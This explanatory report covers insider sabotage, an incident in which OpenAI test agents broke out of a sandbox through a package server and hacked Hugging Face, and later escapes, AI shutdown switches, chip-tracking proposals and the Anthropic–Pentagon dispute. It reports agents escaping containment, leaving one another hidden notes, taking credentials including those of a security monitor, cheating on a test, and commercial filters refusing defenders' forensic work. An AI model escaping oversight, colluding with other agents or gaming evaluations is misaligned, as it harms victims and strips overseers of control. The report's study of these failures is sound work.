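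An employer can also act well before a dismissal. James Robinson, head of security at the software company Netskope, suggested to The Stack that companies sort staff by how much access they have and adjust their caution during trial and notice periods. Under such a policy, Lu's reduced role in 2018 might have prompted a review. But most people who lose responsibilities at work don't sabotage anything, and a company that treats them all as suspects will lose their goodwill. Robinson recommends involving works councils from the start, so that staff can see the programme is not general surveillance.

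### What a second person could have caught

In Austin, a second employee could have checked before each command whether the buyer was behind on payments. That check would need a payment record the sender couldn't edit, since someone was also altering the dealer's files. A second approval also adds little protection if colleagues know one another's passwords, because one person can then give both approvals. A simple limit on the number of commands might have worked nearly as well, since only the total was unusual, as at Stryker. The commands affected more than 100 cars in five days, which is over 20 a day and about one in eleven of all the cars with the device.

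Another developer who read Lu's lockout code could fairly easily have questioned it without guessing at Lu's motives, because there is no business reason to shut out thousands of people when one developer's account closes. But reviewers miss things, colleagues often approve each other's work without reading it closely, and Lu could have chosen a less revealing name for the code. The larger problem is that review covers only the software submitted for it. The indictment describes the code on the server as unauthorised, so Eaton also needed a way to detect software on its servers that nobody had approved.

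Requiring a second approver would not have prevented the CrowdStrike screenshots, because viewing the screen was presumably part of the insider's job and anyone can photograph a monitor without system approval. The company could only limit what each person could see and watch for signs of a leak. Its internal investigation did find the insider, but CrowdStrike has not explained how it identified him or how long he had been sharing images.

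### How common insider sabotage is

Court cases show that insider sabotage happens, but they cannot show how often. Information Age lists several cases besides Lu's, including that of a dismissed IT worker in Singapore who deleted about 180 of a former employer's virtual servers. The Justice Department's computer crime section has secured more than 180 convictions since 2020, but that total covers all cybercrime, and the department does not count insiders separately.

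In 2010, after ten years in the business, Pay Technologies had hundreds of thousands of devices in service, and Krueger said Austin was the only breach. That would make such attacks very rare for this product. But the figure comes from the seller, which might never have heard about a dealer who disabled one car out of spite.

Employers also have reasons to keep quiet. CrowdStrike said nothing publicly about its insider for weeks, until the hackers posted the screenshots, and a company that isn't exposed this way may never say anything. But prosecutors and reporters pick out the dramatic cases, which can make sabotage seem more frequent than it is. The Stack found Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies hiring insider-risk specialists in late 2025. This hiring is a sign of concern, and perhaps of how much these companies have to lose, but it doesn't measure how often insiders attack.

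Every additional person with access adds risk, so an employer can reduce its own risk by limiting access, even without knowing how common insider attacks are. After the attack, Texas Auto Center cut the number of employees who could use the immobiliser system and planned to reset the passwords each time someone left, according to ITBusiness.ca.

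## The test sandbox in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by operating a computer. It writes a program, runs it, reads the result and tries again, sometimes for hours. Developers test agents in a sandbox to contain any damage, but an agent can't do much work without some access. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents for hacking ability. Without being told to by anyone at OpenAI, the agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets that developers share.

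### Why the sandbox had a link to the outside

Programmers use packages, which are ready-made pieces of software for common jobs such as reading a spreadsheet, and download them from public collections on the internet. Without them, an agent will fail many tasks for reasons unrelated to its ability. A tester can connect the sandbox to the internet, but that removes most of the containment. Installing packages in advance is safer, but the tester has to guess which ones each task will need.

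As a compromise, OpenAI ran a package server inside its research network, using Artifactory, a product from the software company JFrog. Agents could request packages from this server but had no internet connection of their own. The server had one so that it could fetch packages it did not yet hold. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as highly isolated, with package installation as the only network access.

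The package server was therefore part of the sandbox's trusted computing base. The agents stayed off the internet only as long as the server did nothing for them except fetch packages. Package servers mostly serve programmers, who have little reason to attack them, but OpenAI relied on this one to confine agents that were looking for software flaws.

Many tests also used the same server with the same login. OpenAI meant agents in separate tests to work alone, but they began leaving one another messages on the server.

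### Warning signs from May to July

The trouble began during training, two months before the break-in. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes an agent that was given a task on 8 May that required files from the internet. The agent could not reach them, and it tried and failed to get out through the package server. On 12 May another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file, and other agents soon found these notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the server. At about that time an OpenAI team noticed that an agent was using the notes, and also noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

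On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the server. A security monitor raised an alert the next day, and the staff who responded traced the activity to a hacking evaluation. They also saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. But the on-call staff misjudged how serious the activity was and advised that the test did not have to stop.

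The agents' heavy use crashed the server late on 4 July. This time OpenAI opened a security incident, found the administrator-level break-in and took the server offline. It rebuilt the server, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

The managers leading the response still did not understand the messages, although one team had seen them in May and responders had described them in June. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. The company had most of the information it needed by the end of June, but nobody with the authority to keep the evaluations closed had put it together.

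### The break-in

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart. They had exploited the package server again, through a flaw that was unknown at the time. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI was running a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to use a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. These made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents looked elsewhere for the answers and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. Most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they believed that the marking program also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the intrusion could not have improved their scores.

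Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the break-in was unethical and refused to take part. Their refusal did not stop the others, which continued the intrusion.

### How two companies found the same intruder

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not yet know which model the agents used or who was running them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data.

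OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face break-in partly by luck. On 19 July a monitor flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research network, where agents were carrying out a separate attack that had not contributed to the break-in. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved on an outside service. When they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation, so it might have identified the source eventually.

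According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, and two days later members of Congress cited the incident when they introduced a bill on compulsory shutdown powers. Later that month, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, which Fortune (2026) likened to a "stapled sci-fi novel".

The main accounts came out on 26 August, when OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR and Redwood Research had jointly investigated why the models behaved as they did, and OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike to help check its findings about what the agents had done. Much of the public timeline still comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in how the story looked, but its report includes details that embarrass the company, such as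 the decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

### The extent of the damage

On 16 July Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. By August the known damage was larger. The agents had run commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network, code storage and staff messaging. They went from one server to high-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

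The agents also took private data from Hugging Face's users, including a 731-megabyte file from one account, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They changed one private code repository and proposed a further change, but neither led to a release. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and verified that the software it distributes was clean. The incident therefore did not become a SolarWinds-style attack on Hugging Face's users, although the agents had reached some of the systems needed for one.

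The agents used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read data. They also broke into a customer's application running on Modal, a cloud computing company, but did not breach Modal's own platform.

Inside OpenAI, the agents gained administrator control of a group of research machines and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The intrusion had therefore begun to reach the system meant to detect it. The agents also replaced a trusted item on the package server with their own version, but OpenAI found no evidence that another test had used the replacement. The company said that customer data and its public products were unaffected.

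During the clean-up, OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, shut down the family of research models mainly responsible, and removed the package server from the research environment.

### The safeguards OpenAI had switched off

OpenAI ran the evaluation without the filters that normally stop its models from helping with hacking. This was reasonable because a refusal reveals little about whether a model could do the task. A developer needs to know a model's full ability before deciding which protections the public version requires.

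That reason does not explain the lack of monitoring. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but did not use them in this evaluation. A monitor that only alerts staff would not have lowered the agents' scores, so OpenAI could have removed the filters and still used the monitors.

OpenAI says the monitoring it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is plausible but probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June nobody stopped the test. OpenAI also reports that its usual product instructions can cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Those experiments were preliminary, and even with that reduction, a developer that runs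 very large numbers of tests can expect some failures.

### Filters that blocked the defenders

Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder and first tried to analyse it with leading commercial AI models, which it did not name. This meant sending the models large amounts of real attack data, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) gives the same account.

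This was a false trigger. The safeguards exist to stop people from using a model to attack computers, but an investigator may submit exactly the same commands as an attacker, so a stricter filter blocks more investigators as well as more attackers. The intruding agents did not face this obstacle because OpenAI had removed their filters for the test.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and installed it on its own computers. This kept the attack data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face says AI let it finish in hours an analysis that would normally take days, so the refusals do not seem to have delayed it much, though it did not say by how long. A smaller organisation without the hardware to run the model might have been unable to continue its analysis.

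Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, considers the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. Hugging Face, which said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models, advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise warns security teams not to assume that their tools will work on real attack data.

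OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders wider access to its models for security work. Such programmes reduce false triggers because the provider considers who is asking as well as what they ask. But an organisation that applies only after a break-in may lose time, and an intruder who steals an approved defender's login may get the same access.

### Anthropic's test incidents

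Other developers' agents also escaped during testing. By 10 August, Anthropic and Meta had reported similar incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that Anthropic's agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

The word "escaped" can cover two different failures. OpenAI had put a barrier between its agents and the internet, and the agents broke it. If whoever sets up a test, such as an outside supplier, leaves the internet connection on, there is no barrier to break. An agent may then attack a real company while treating it as part of the exercise. The harm to that company could be the same in either case, but the remedies differ. After a barrier is broken, the developer needs to repair it and add a second one behind it. To avoid running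 a test with no barrier, someone needs to check the connection before the test begins. This takes little effort, and a developer can require it from a supplier by contract.

### A second escape and a failed shutdown

Forlini (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the July incident. OpenAI also introduced a rule that staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

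On 20 September a research model in a restricted training environment got through a gap in the network controls and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, five times as long as the August rule allows for a severe alert, until someone stopped it by hand. The direct harm was much smaller than in July.

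OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

### Offline training and a 35-second halt

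In October, OpenAI announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes the wider system. A Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists three layers of containment: the sandbox; a virtual machine that separates each job from the computer beneath it; and a boundary that cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, to find gaps before a model in training does.

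OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a new shutdown switch of the same name, a central system that tracks every research job that runs a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job needs permission to keep using the model, and Control Room can withdraw that permission. The halt is delayed because the system stores permissions briefly instead of checking them every time. The shared computers that run the models check the permissions, so the halt does not depend on each researcher writing a working stop function into a program.

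If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, frontier research jobs lose permission to run, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统*, 2026). An agent therefore cannot keep working simply by disabling the switch. But anyone who can take Control Room offline can halt OpenAI's frontier research. This seems a reasonable tradeoff, because a needless halt wastes the company's time and money but doesn't endanger anyone outside it. OpenAI has separate shutdown arrangements for its customer-facing services, where a sudden stop could do more harm.

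The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic monitor decides to stop a job. In July, the agents first entered Hugging Face's systems eight days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the evaluation, and a faster switch would have made no difference in that time. OpenAI now monitors all research use of its frontier models and automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

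Offline training also protects only during training. Before releasing a model, OpenAI lets its staff use it for ordinary work, with access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. At that stage, it relies mainly on the model's own behaviour, filters and monitors. It requires tests of the model's behaviour and the monitors before the model leaves the sandbox.

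## Proposals to locate or disable AI chips remotely

OpenAI can halt a research job quickly because it runs the computers that the job depends on. A government that restricts exports of AI chips loses that kind of control once the chips leave the country. Most of these chips, which do the calculations for training and running AI models, are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. The United States limits sales of the most advanced ones to China, but smugglers evade the limits. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaign page in favour of tracking, cites an estimate that 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion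 to $7 billion, were smuggled in 2024.

Public debate often confuses three proposals. A chip could be required to report its location, to run only while someone keeps renewing its licence, or to shut down on a remote command.

### Locating, licensing and disabling

To verify a chip's location, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a new number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) explains that modern AI chips already contain a unique key for proving their identity, and that manufacturers could add the timing check through a firmware update. The secret key stays inside the chip. The manufacturer keeps what it needs to recognise each chip's signature, and a separate key for signing firmware so that chips accept an update as genuine. The manufacturer, the chip's owner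 or a government could run the landmark servers.

Under a licensing scheme, a chip runs only while it holds a current permission. The licensor might sign a permission that lets one particular chip run for 30 days, after which the chip slows down or stops. A keep-alive signal works the same way but must arrive more often, perhaps every hour. Both need a clock or counter that the owner cannot turn back and firmware that the owner cannot replace, which may require new hardware. Whoever holds the signing key decides which chips run. That could be the manufacturer, the US Commerce Department, or both with half a key each, like the two agencies in the Clipper scheme. Without a current permission, a licensed chip stops by default, as OpenAI's frontier research jobs do if Control Room breaks down.

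A chip with a kill switch runs by default and stops when it receives a signed order. It needs a network connection, firmware that carries out the order, and someone who holds the signing key. This is a poor defence against smuggling, because a chip kept off the internet never receives the order. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another possibility, called geofencing, in which the chip determines its own location and restricts itself in places subject to export controls, without needing a remote command.

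### What a signal's delay can establish

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a landmark server sends a request to a chip and receives the reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server.

The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours, network equipment holds data in queues and the chip needs time to sign its answer. An owner can add delay to make a chip look farther away, but can make it look closer only by finding a faster route, such as a radio link, whose signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km per second. A cautious inspector would therefore treat a 10-millisecond round trip as proof that the chip is within 1,500 km, rather than 1,000 km.

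Whether that is good enough depends on geography. A circle of 1,500 km around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta but no part of mainland China, so an answer within 10 milliseconds to a server in Singapore would show that the chip is not in mainland China. Hanoi is only about 130 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need an answer within about one millisecond to rule China out.

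*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* proposes combining the delays from several servers, since the chip must lie where the circles around them all overlap. The Action Fund says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). Achieving this with one server would require a round trip of 0.8 milliseconds, so the accuracy depends on landmark servers being close to the data centres or well spaced around them.

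A location check also cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing time on chips in Malaysia, and those chips will correctly report their location. The check could fail if someone extracted the chip's key, because another computer near the landmark server could then answer in the chip's place.

An inspector also cannot learn much from a chip's failure to respond. The chip may be in a smuggler's warehouse, but it may also be switched off, disconnected by a broken cable, or in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security. Under a location scheme, someone then has to look for the chip, whereas under a licensing scheme it eventually stops working, whatever the reason it did not respond.

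### The H20 investigation and Nvidia's denial

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in covered chips. In *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy objected that the bill also told the department to assess further mechanisms, including ones that could slow a chip or shut it down. The claim that the bill mandates a kill switch probably began with this provision, which only required the department to study such mechanisms. By mid-July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) had added inspections and company certifications as alternatives to location signals.

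Around the end of that month, China's Cyberspace Administration announced that it was investigating Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The Trump administration had just said it would allow H20 exports again. The regulator was concerned that the chips might contain tracking or shutdown features, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*.

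Nvidia replied within days in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denying that its chips had any such features and arguing that they never should. It argued mainly that a built-in control creates a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Texas Auto Center had a similar system, and the disabled cars in Austin support Nvidia's point.

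Nvidia's other arguments are weaker. It cited the Clipper chip as a back door that adversaries could exploit, but the flaw Blaze found did not let outsiders listen in. It also rejected the comparison with the remote-wipe feature on phones, because that feature is optional software under the user's control. The owner's consent makes such a mechanism more legitimate, but it does not prevent attackers from taking it over. Stryker controlled its own device-management service, and attackers still used it to erase the company's laptops.

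The statement also did not address whether chips should report their location, which was the question before Congress. Export Compliance Daily noted at the time that the bill would not mandate kill switches. It also reported that some policy experts had a more relevant worry, that a location requirement could lead to more intrusive controls later.

### Nvidia's own location software

Four months after its denial, Nvidia had built location software. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that the company had demonstrated it privately and planned to offer it as an optional update. The software uses the chips' confidential-computing features, which protect data during processing and let a chip prove its identity. According to The Decoder, it estimates location from network delay rather than satellite positioning. Nvidia markets the product, Fleet Intelligence,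 as a way for customers to monitor their chips across data centres.

This did not contradict the August statement, because customers chose whether to install the software and nothing in these accounts suggests that it can disable a chip. But it undercut the industry's claim that the technology might not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review, adds that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions. The product itself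 is better evidence of feasibility than Foster's recollection, though it does not prove that the method will work in every data centre.

Optional software is a limited defence against smuggling because smugglers will not install it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where their chips were, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Faisal says the rule covers "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, and that US government auditors could use the tracking data. Dille's *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (2026) notes that Huang was due to testify before Congress that week.

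### The bill's place in the defence act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill in March 2026, by a vote of 42–0 according to the Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that Senate leaders would include the bill in a package of amendments, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which covers chip sales, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment.

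Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). It would also ban exports of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require a licence for remote access to AI chips, which would cover some of the users that a location check misses.

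The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) confirmed on 9 December that the Chip Security Act, then still a proposal, was in the House's final version, and predicted that Congress would pass it within days.

### Whether the bill requires a kill switch

The bill neither requires nor forbids a kill switch, although supporters say that it forbids one. The detailed wording is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered for the defence bill on 28 June. Under its rules of interpretation, nothing in the section directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The section also does not direct the Secretary to require mechanisms that would meaningfully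 undermine a chip's cybersecurity, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

The Action Fund reads this as an explicit ban. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) likewise told members of Congress that the bill ensures the required mechanisms will not affect how chips work. But an official may still be free to do what a law does not direct them to do. Under the June wording, the Secretary must review the mechanisms within two years and may then require "enhanced" ones. The amendment also preserves the Secretary's other powers under export law.

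A future Secretary could therefore claim the power to require a kill switch. A court might well disagree, because the amendment's definition lists ways to check whether someone has diverted a chip, not ways to disable it. If Congress wants a ban, it could state explicitly that the Secretary may not require a kill switch.

Instead of location signals, the Secretary could accept periodic inspections, or statements from a reliable company that it still controls all its chips. These alternatives address the industry's objection that some data centres have no internet connection. But Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections at predictable times would give a smuggler a chance to prepare. The department would do better to make inspections random or give very short notice.

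The June amendment gives the Secretary up to a year to issue a final rule and covers only exported products for AI data centres. Nvidia's warning that its chips are in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar therefore mostly doesn't apply to it. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act before December, so the final tracking provision may also differ from the June wording. Shepardson and Freifeld mention no power to disable chips in their account of the December text.

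### Stolen keys and mass shutdowns

The harm from a stolen key depends on which proposal governments adopt. A kill switch key would be the most dangerous, because an intruder who had it could shut down every connected chip at the same time. The Stryker attackers had similar central control over one company's devices, but a kill switch built into AI chips could affect chips at many companies.

Someone who stole a licensing key could issue licences to smuggled chips and keep them running, but could not send a stop order. Once the licensor discovered the theft, it would have to replace the key and make every honest customer's chips recognise the new one. An attacker could also cause a mass shutdown without stealing anything, by keeping the licensing service offline.

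As a hypothetical example, if licences last 30 days, chips renew on the last day and renewal dates are spread evenly through the month, a three-day licensing outage would stop a tenth of the chips. Letting chips renew a week early would prevent this, but a smuggled chip could still run for up to 30 days after its last renewal. A shorter licence would stop smuggled chips sooner but leave honest customers more exposed to outages.

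An attack on location checks would most likely produce a wrong location. A thief who extracted one chip's key could hide that chip's location, and someone who interfered with the network could make chips that are where they should be appear to be elsewhere. Under the June amendment, the owner would have reasonable time to investigate or repair the fault before any report to the Commerce Department, and the chips would keep working in the meantime.

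Supporters say that location software could not disable a chip and would use secure channels Nvidia already has. That is a good reply to the charge that the bill would build a new back door into the hardware. It is less reassuring about mistakes, because the CrowdStrike update that crashed customers' computers was also meant only to collect data. The firmware-signing key is also a risk under all three proposals, because an intruder who could sign Nvidia's updates might install code that stops chips, even if Congress had asked only for their location. The key exists whether or not the bill passes, but compulsory updates would make more customers depend on it.

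The location records would need protection too. According to the Action Fund, companies would keep the data and notify the government only if there was a problem. But the June amendment allows the Secretary to keep a record of the location and current user of every chip covered. Anyone who stole that record would learn where exported American AI chips are around the world and who is using them.

### Foreign buyers and Nvidia's interests

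The H20 investigation suggests that a supplier can lose its customers' trust on suspicion alone. China opened it without publicly showing that the chips had a kill switch, and a buyer cannot easily check a supplier's denial that one exists. Beijing later denounced the defence bill's chip measures as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. China also objects to losing access to the chips, so its reaction is a poor guide to what buyers in allied countries would accept. Those buyers would have much more reason to refuse a chip that Washington could switch off than one whose location an inspector could confirm.

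The Action Fund replies that tracking would help American exporters. Without it, the Fund argues, the United States must either accept smuggling or block sales to countries where smuggling is likely, and customers there may then turn to Chinese suppliers. Under the June amendment, the Secretary may recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, but the amendment does not promise them, so a buyer who accepted tracking might get nothing in return. The Secretary could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, among other conditions.

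Nvidia had a commercial reason to oppose anything that might alarm Chinese customers or block sales to them. Faisal reports that the company still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, although it had told investors to expect no further revenue there. In 2025 it lobbied successfully against the Gain AI Act, an earlier export measure. By late 2026 it also had a reason to support some tracking, because it needed to show Congress that it could control where its chips went. Prosecutors were examining whether Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, had helped smuggle Nvidia products into China, which Megaspeed denies.

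## Who can switch off a deployed model: Anthropic, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department

A government that can give orders to the company running an AI model can stop the model without a switch inside the chip. In 2026 two parts of the US government took opposite views of Anthropic's control over its models. In March the Pentagon told a court that the company might cut off the military during an operation. In June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreigners, and within hours every customer had lost access to two models.

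### Where the model runs

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy, so stopping a model is up to whoever controls the computers it runs on.

Most people use frontier models on servers that the developer owns or rents. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that requests and answers travel over the internet, but the weights never leave those servers. The developer can refuse to serve one customer, one country or everyone, starting with the next request. A government that can compel the developer has the same power indirectly, and so would an intruder who took over the developer's controls.

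A customer with secret work may install a copy of the model on a closed network that the developer cannot reach. Only the customer's staff can then switch it off. The developer has shaped the model's behaviour through training, and the customer still depends on the developer for the next version, but withholding that version would not stop the old one from running.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Hugging Face used such a model, GLM-5.2, when commercial models refused to help it investigate the July break-in. The developer can take down the download page but cannot stop the copies people already have, and its government would have to find each copy to stop it. Users are therefore protected if a supplier withdraws a model, but nobody can recall one that proves dangerous.

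### How the Pentagon dispute began

Judge Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is the most detailed public record of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

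In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that operate without human involvement. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that Congress had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. The Pentagon later told the court that it had no interest in either use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. If so, the two sides disagreed more about who should decide how the military uses Claude than about any planned use.

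On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would label the company a "supply chain risk" or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first treats a company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. On 4 March the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close here".

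Congress created the supply chain label in 2010 to keep malicious code and counterfeit parts out of military systems. The law covers the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. The Pentagon can exclude a labelled supplier from sensitive systems, even as a subcontractor. It had never applied the label to an American company before Anthropic, according to the think tank CEPA. The Pentagon also relied on a 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

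### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

In a court filing on 17 March, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour before or during combat if the company felt the military was crossing its "red lines". Michael said in a declaration dated the same day that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to do so.

Michael had two main pieces of evidence. By his account, Anthropic said at a meeting in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation. But Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to it.

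Anthropic responded to the Pentagon's fears on 22 April by telling the appeals court in Washington that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is in the Pentagon's classified networks, according to an Associated Press story carried by WJXT, *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*. Axios' *Anthropic* reports that the company also denied having any kind of "kill switch".

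Anthropic explained why in its evidence to the San Francisco court. It hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and has no access to it afterwards. The installed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot update it the way a software company updates a program. Instead, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it in operations. The military version includes a simple monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

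The government did not rebut this evidence. A week after his first declaration, Michael submitted another that no longer mentioned shutting off access and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future model, but they conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

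Anthropic's argument about a kill switch is therefore stronger than the Pentagon's. The Pentagon's argument about new versions is harder to dismiss. Altered SolarWinds updates went unnoticed for months, and a model's weights are even harder to inspect than a program, so testers could miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions. But the military runs this risk with every AI supplier. To single out Anthropic, it needed a reason to think the company was more likely to commit sabotage, and it relied mainly on Anthropic's public criticism and its stance in the negotiations.

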